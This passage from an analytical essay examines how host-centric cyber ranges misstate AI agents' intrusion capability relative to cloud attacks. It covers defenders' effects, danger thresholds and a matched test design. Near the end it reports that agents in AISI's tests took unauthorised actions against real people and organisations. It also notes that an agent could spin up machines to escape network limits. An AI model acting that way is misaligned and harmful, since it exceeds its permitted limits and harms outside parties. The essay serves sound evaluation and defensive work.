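Neither factor in the formula is well known. The cloud's share of real attacks can't be estimated from published cases, because security companies see a very skewed sample. The agent's advantage in the cloud may be small or even negative. The top agents on Wiz's leaderboard did slightly worse on cloud tasks than on web tasks, so a web-only test would have slightly overstated their success on an even mix of the two.

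The formula also assumes that each intrusion is either a host attack or a cloud attack, but many real intrusions combine the two. If the attacker must succeed at both, and the two are independent, the chance of success is the product of the two success rates. If the attacker can try both and needs only one to work, the intrusion fails only when both attacks fail.

| What the attacker needs | Calculation | Chance of success |
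|---|---|---|
| To succeed at one kind, equally likely to be host or cloud | (0.4 + 0.7) ÷ 2 | 55% |
| To succeed at both | 0.4 × 0.7 | 28% |
| To succeed at either, after trying both | 1 − 0.6 × 0.3 | 82% |

The host-only score of 40% is too low in two of these cases and too high in the third. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face were closest to the 28% case, because they needed software flaws to get in and credentials to spread. A criminal who wants any valuable data from a company with both an office network and a cloud account is closer to the 82% case. Even if that criminal's agent were no better at cloud attacks than at host attacks, with a 40% success rate on each, it would succeed by at least one route 64% of the time, which is still above the host-only score.

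### What defenders do to the estimate

A range without defenders measures how often an agent succeeds when nobody interferes. To estimate its success against a defended company, we also need the chance that it finishes before anyone stops it. Suppose that chance is 70% for host attacks and 50% for cloud attacks, because the cloud provider logs API calls in one place:

| | Host attacks | Cloud attacks | Even mix |
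|---|---|---|---|
| Success with no defenders | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| Chance of finishing before a response | 70% | 50% | |
| Success against defenders | 28% | 35% | about 32% |

The host-only range still gives 40%, so it now overstates the agent's capability, even though the agent remains better at cloud attacks. If defenders were equally good at stopping host and cloud attacks, more than about 73% of attacks (0.40 ÷ 0.55) would have to finish in time for the range to understate the agent's capability.

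Many companies are probably that easy to attack, since basic monitoring can miss an agent entirely, as it did at AISI. The same score could therefore understate the danger to a company that ignores its alerts and overstate it for one that acts on them quickly.

The best evidence of how much defenders matter is *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), in which an attacking agent ran on the same networks with and without AI defenders. The defenders could secure machines, look for intruders and respond during the attack.

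| Network | Without a defender | With an AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| Two MHBench networks, of 6 and 30 hosts | Attacker captured every flag | No flags, with the most effective defence |
| Military intelligence exercise | Took over all 16 hosts | Took over none |
| Company network | Took over 11 of 13 hosts | Took over 45% fewer, and took three times as long |

These effects are very large, but we can't treat them as detection rates. The defenders also fixed weaknesses, so some attacks failed because the weakness they needed was gone. Few companies have a defender continuously watching six machines with full control over them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues include staff of a security company and a cyber range vendor, both of which have an interest in showing that ranges need AI defenders.

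In one of the failures, a smaller defending model detected the attacker on the company network ten times sooner than the leading model did. But it didn't replace the stolen credentials, and it locked itself out of machines it was supposed to protect. The attacker took over 11 of the 13 hosts, as many as with no defender.

The experiment had no matching cloud attacks, so we don't know whether the same defenders would have stopped more or fewer intruders in the cloud. Without that comparison, we can't say whether host-centric ranges understate or overstate AI intrusion capability.

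### Wrong levels, wrong rankings and missed thresholds

A range that understates every model's capability by about 15 points can still show evaluators which model is best and how fast models are improving. It would mislead them only if they took its scores as a forecast of how many real attacks would succeed.

A host-only range can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose model A succeeds in 50% of host attacks and 50% of cloud attacks, while model B succeeds in 40% of host attacks and 70% of cloud attacks. A host-only range would rank A first. With an even mix of attacks, B leads by 55% to 50%, and it leads whenever cloud attacks make up more than a third of the mix. A government deciding which model to study more closely could therefore choose the wrong one. This can happen with real agents, since the second- and third-placed agents on Wiz's leaderboard had nearly opposite strengths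 in cloud and web attacks.

The most serious error would be to miss a danger threshold. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

A model could meet the condition about novel strategies without writing an exploit, for example by finding new routes through the permissions of well-secured cloud accounts. But OpenAI cited GPT-5.5's limited success at finding and exploiting new software flaws when it concluded that the model didn't meet the condition. That is reasonable if the two abilities improve together. If they don't, OpenAI could wrongly place below the threshold a model that was much better at finding routes through permissions than at exploiting software flaws.

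The lack of cloud tests already matters somewhat less for the strongest models. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, largely from tests on software, and no cloud test could have raised that classification. Their absence matters more for a model that is still poor at exploitation, such as Kimi K3.

### What a completed range can hide

The more often agents finish a range, the less their score can understate their true success rate. An agent that finishes The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts scores 70%, so its true rate can be at most 30 points higher. A score of 100% can only be right or too high. The claim that host-centric ranges understate success rates therefore mattered much more when agents rarely finished them.

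Evaluators also can't tell models apart when they all get full scores. On its short tasks, AISI has to cap the tokens a model uses, because without a cap the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate how long a task they can handle. AISI expects the same problem with undefended ranges, and plans new ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response.

In Irregular's tests, Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws. It averaged 59% on long scenarios, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score for avoiding detection hardly changed. An undefended host range mainly tests the skills on which Astra already scored 100%, so we couldn't infer from a perfect score there whether it could stay hidden or find its way through an unfamiliar cloud account.

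Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues think AI defenders would keep ranges difficult, because the defenders improve along with the attackers. This would make scores harder to compare over time. Attackers could keep scoring 30% for years while becoming far more dangerous to companies that still have old defences. Evaluators could avoid this by testing every new attacker against one unchanged defender as well as the latest one.

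### A matched test

Matched pairs of host and cloud scenarios would show how much host-centric ranges mislead, as long as both sides had defenders. One pair might look like this:

| | Host scenario | Cloud scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An ordinary user's account on a workstation | An ordinary employee's cloud role |
| Main obstacle | A flaw in the software on a database server | A chain of permissions that leads to the database |
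| Time an expert needs | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Monitoring | Sensors on every machine | A log of API calls, with alerts |
| Response to a serious alert | Disconnect the machine after 15 minutes | Cancel the credential after 15 minutes |
| Goal | Copy the customer records | Copy the customer records |

The two sides should have equal defences, meaning that a company would spend about the same on each and respond equally fast. Evaluators shouldn't adjust the monitoring until it catches the same share of attacks on both sides, because one thing they want to measure is whether defenders notice one kind of attack more easily than the other.

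Evaluators could also record when each alert occurs without responding to it. Suppose an agent sets off its first serious alert after 12 minutes and copies the records after 20. A company that responds within 5 minutes would have stopped it, but one that needs half an hour would not. Evaluators could then estimate the success rate for any response time from one set of runs. They would have to tell the agent that alerts count against it, since otherwise it has no reason to avoid them. They should also repeat some runs with a real response, because an agent that loses its credential may find another. OpenAI's scenario with a lockout already does a simple version of this, and two of the three models in the main comparison failed it.

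Expert time is only a rough way to match difficulty. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* offers a more detailed method. Evaluators divide a scenario into steps and score from 0 to 10 how much human skill each step requires in each of five abilities: finding flaws, writing exploits, gathering information, deceiving people and staying hidden. They also give planning a single score for the whole scenario.

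If a step requires two abilities with scores *a* and *b*, its difficulty is ln(eᵃ + eᵇ − 1). The harder ability largely determines the result, so a step that scores 3.0 for exploit writing and 1.9 for staying hidden comes out at 3.2. Irregular's worked example is based on the methods of a Russian espionage group. The hardest of its ten steps involved reusing stolen credentials to reach a second machine, so misusing an account isn't always the easy part of an attack, at least for people.

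This would let evaluators give both scenarios in a pair similar scores for planning and staying hidden. But none of the six abilities is specifically about permissions, so evaluators would probably count a route through cloud roles partly as gathering information and partly as planning, and two evaluators might divide it differently. Irregular acknowledges that the scale is subjective and has colleagues review its scores. Timing experts on at least some of the pairs would be a sensible check.

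Real attack routes through cloud systems may be shorter or longer than those through hosts. To allow for this, evaluators could build pairs of cloud and host tasks that take experts 1, 8 and 20 hours, publish the results for each length separately, and let others weight them by whatever mix of lengths they think is realistic.

### Why nobody has run one

The cloud half of the test needs a control plane, and the main providers' control planes are proprietary, so evaluators can either emulate one or rent a real one. An emulator stays the same from year to year, but it may get the provider's rules wrong. For instance, an emulator that missed one of AWS's exceptions for permissions boundaries could allow attacks that AWS blocks, or the reverse.

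A real control plane applies the correct rules, but its behavior changes over time. In 2026, AWS twice made its error messages for denied requests more informative. A model tested in December 2026 could therefore outperform one tested in December 2025 partly because the error messages were more helpful. To compare models fairly, evaluators would have to rerun older models whenever they tested a new one.

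Controlled experiments on a real cloud provider are possible. *Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments* (2026) reports 534 observations from a dedicated AWS research account, covering 13 scenario families that include gaining permissions, exposing stored data and removing a permissions boundary. The study was about scoring policy risk, not testing agents, but evaluators could build agent tasks from similar scenarios.

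AISI's exercise on its own platform came closer to a realistic test. AISI built the autonomous part as a repeatable evaluation in its own testing software. But it has since fixed the weaknesses the agents found, so testing a later model on them would require a copy of the old platform and a host scenario to go with it.

Cost and expert time are also obstacles. A full-length run on The Last Ones cost AISI about $85 in model fees with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An unpaired comparison might need 90 scenarios of each kind, and ten attempts at each would cost about $153,000 per model. If each scenario took an expert 20 hours, timing one expert on each would take 3,600 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Pairing would reduce these numbers, but somebody would still have to build the scenarios. Ghanem thinks good ranges are scarce partly because the people who could build them are busy defending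 real networks. Sperisen and colleagues add that active defenders make a test more expensive and its results dependent on the defenders' skill.

Labeling the steps in existing ranges would be a much easier start. AISI already records how far each agent gets through the 32 steps of The Last Ones. If it also published which steps abuse software flaws and which abuse credentials or permissions, others could see where agents get stuck and reweight the results. The labels would show how host-centric the range is, though they wouldn't replace a cloud test.

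The last obstacle is the danger of connecting an agent to live services. After agents in its tests took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, AISI began adding tighter network controls to its ranges and monitoring that can block actions as they happen. It will also require staff to justify giving an agent internet access. A cloud test could allow connections only to the provider's interface and only for test accounts. But an agent with enough permissions can use that interface to start a new machine, which may have its own internet connection. An organisation-wide policy could forbid new machines, though this would also remove a standard way to gain permissions in the cloud, which is to run code under a more powerful role.
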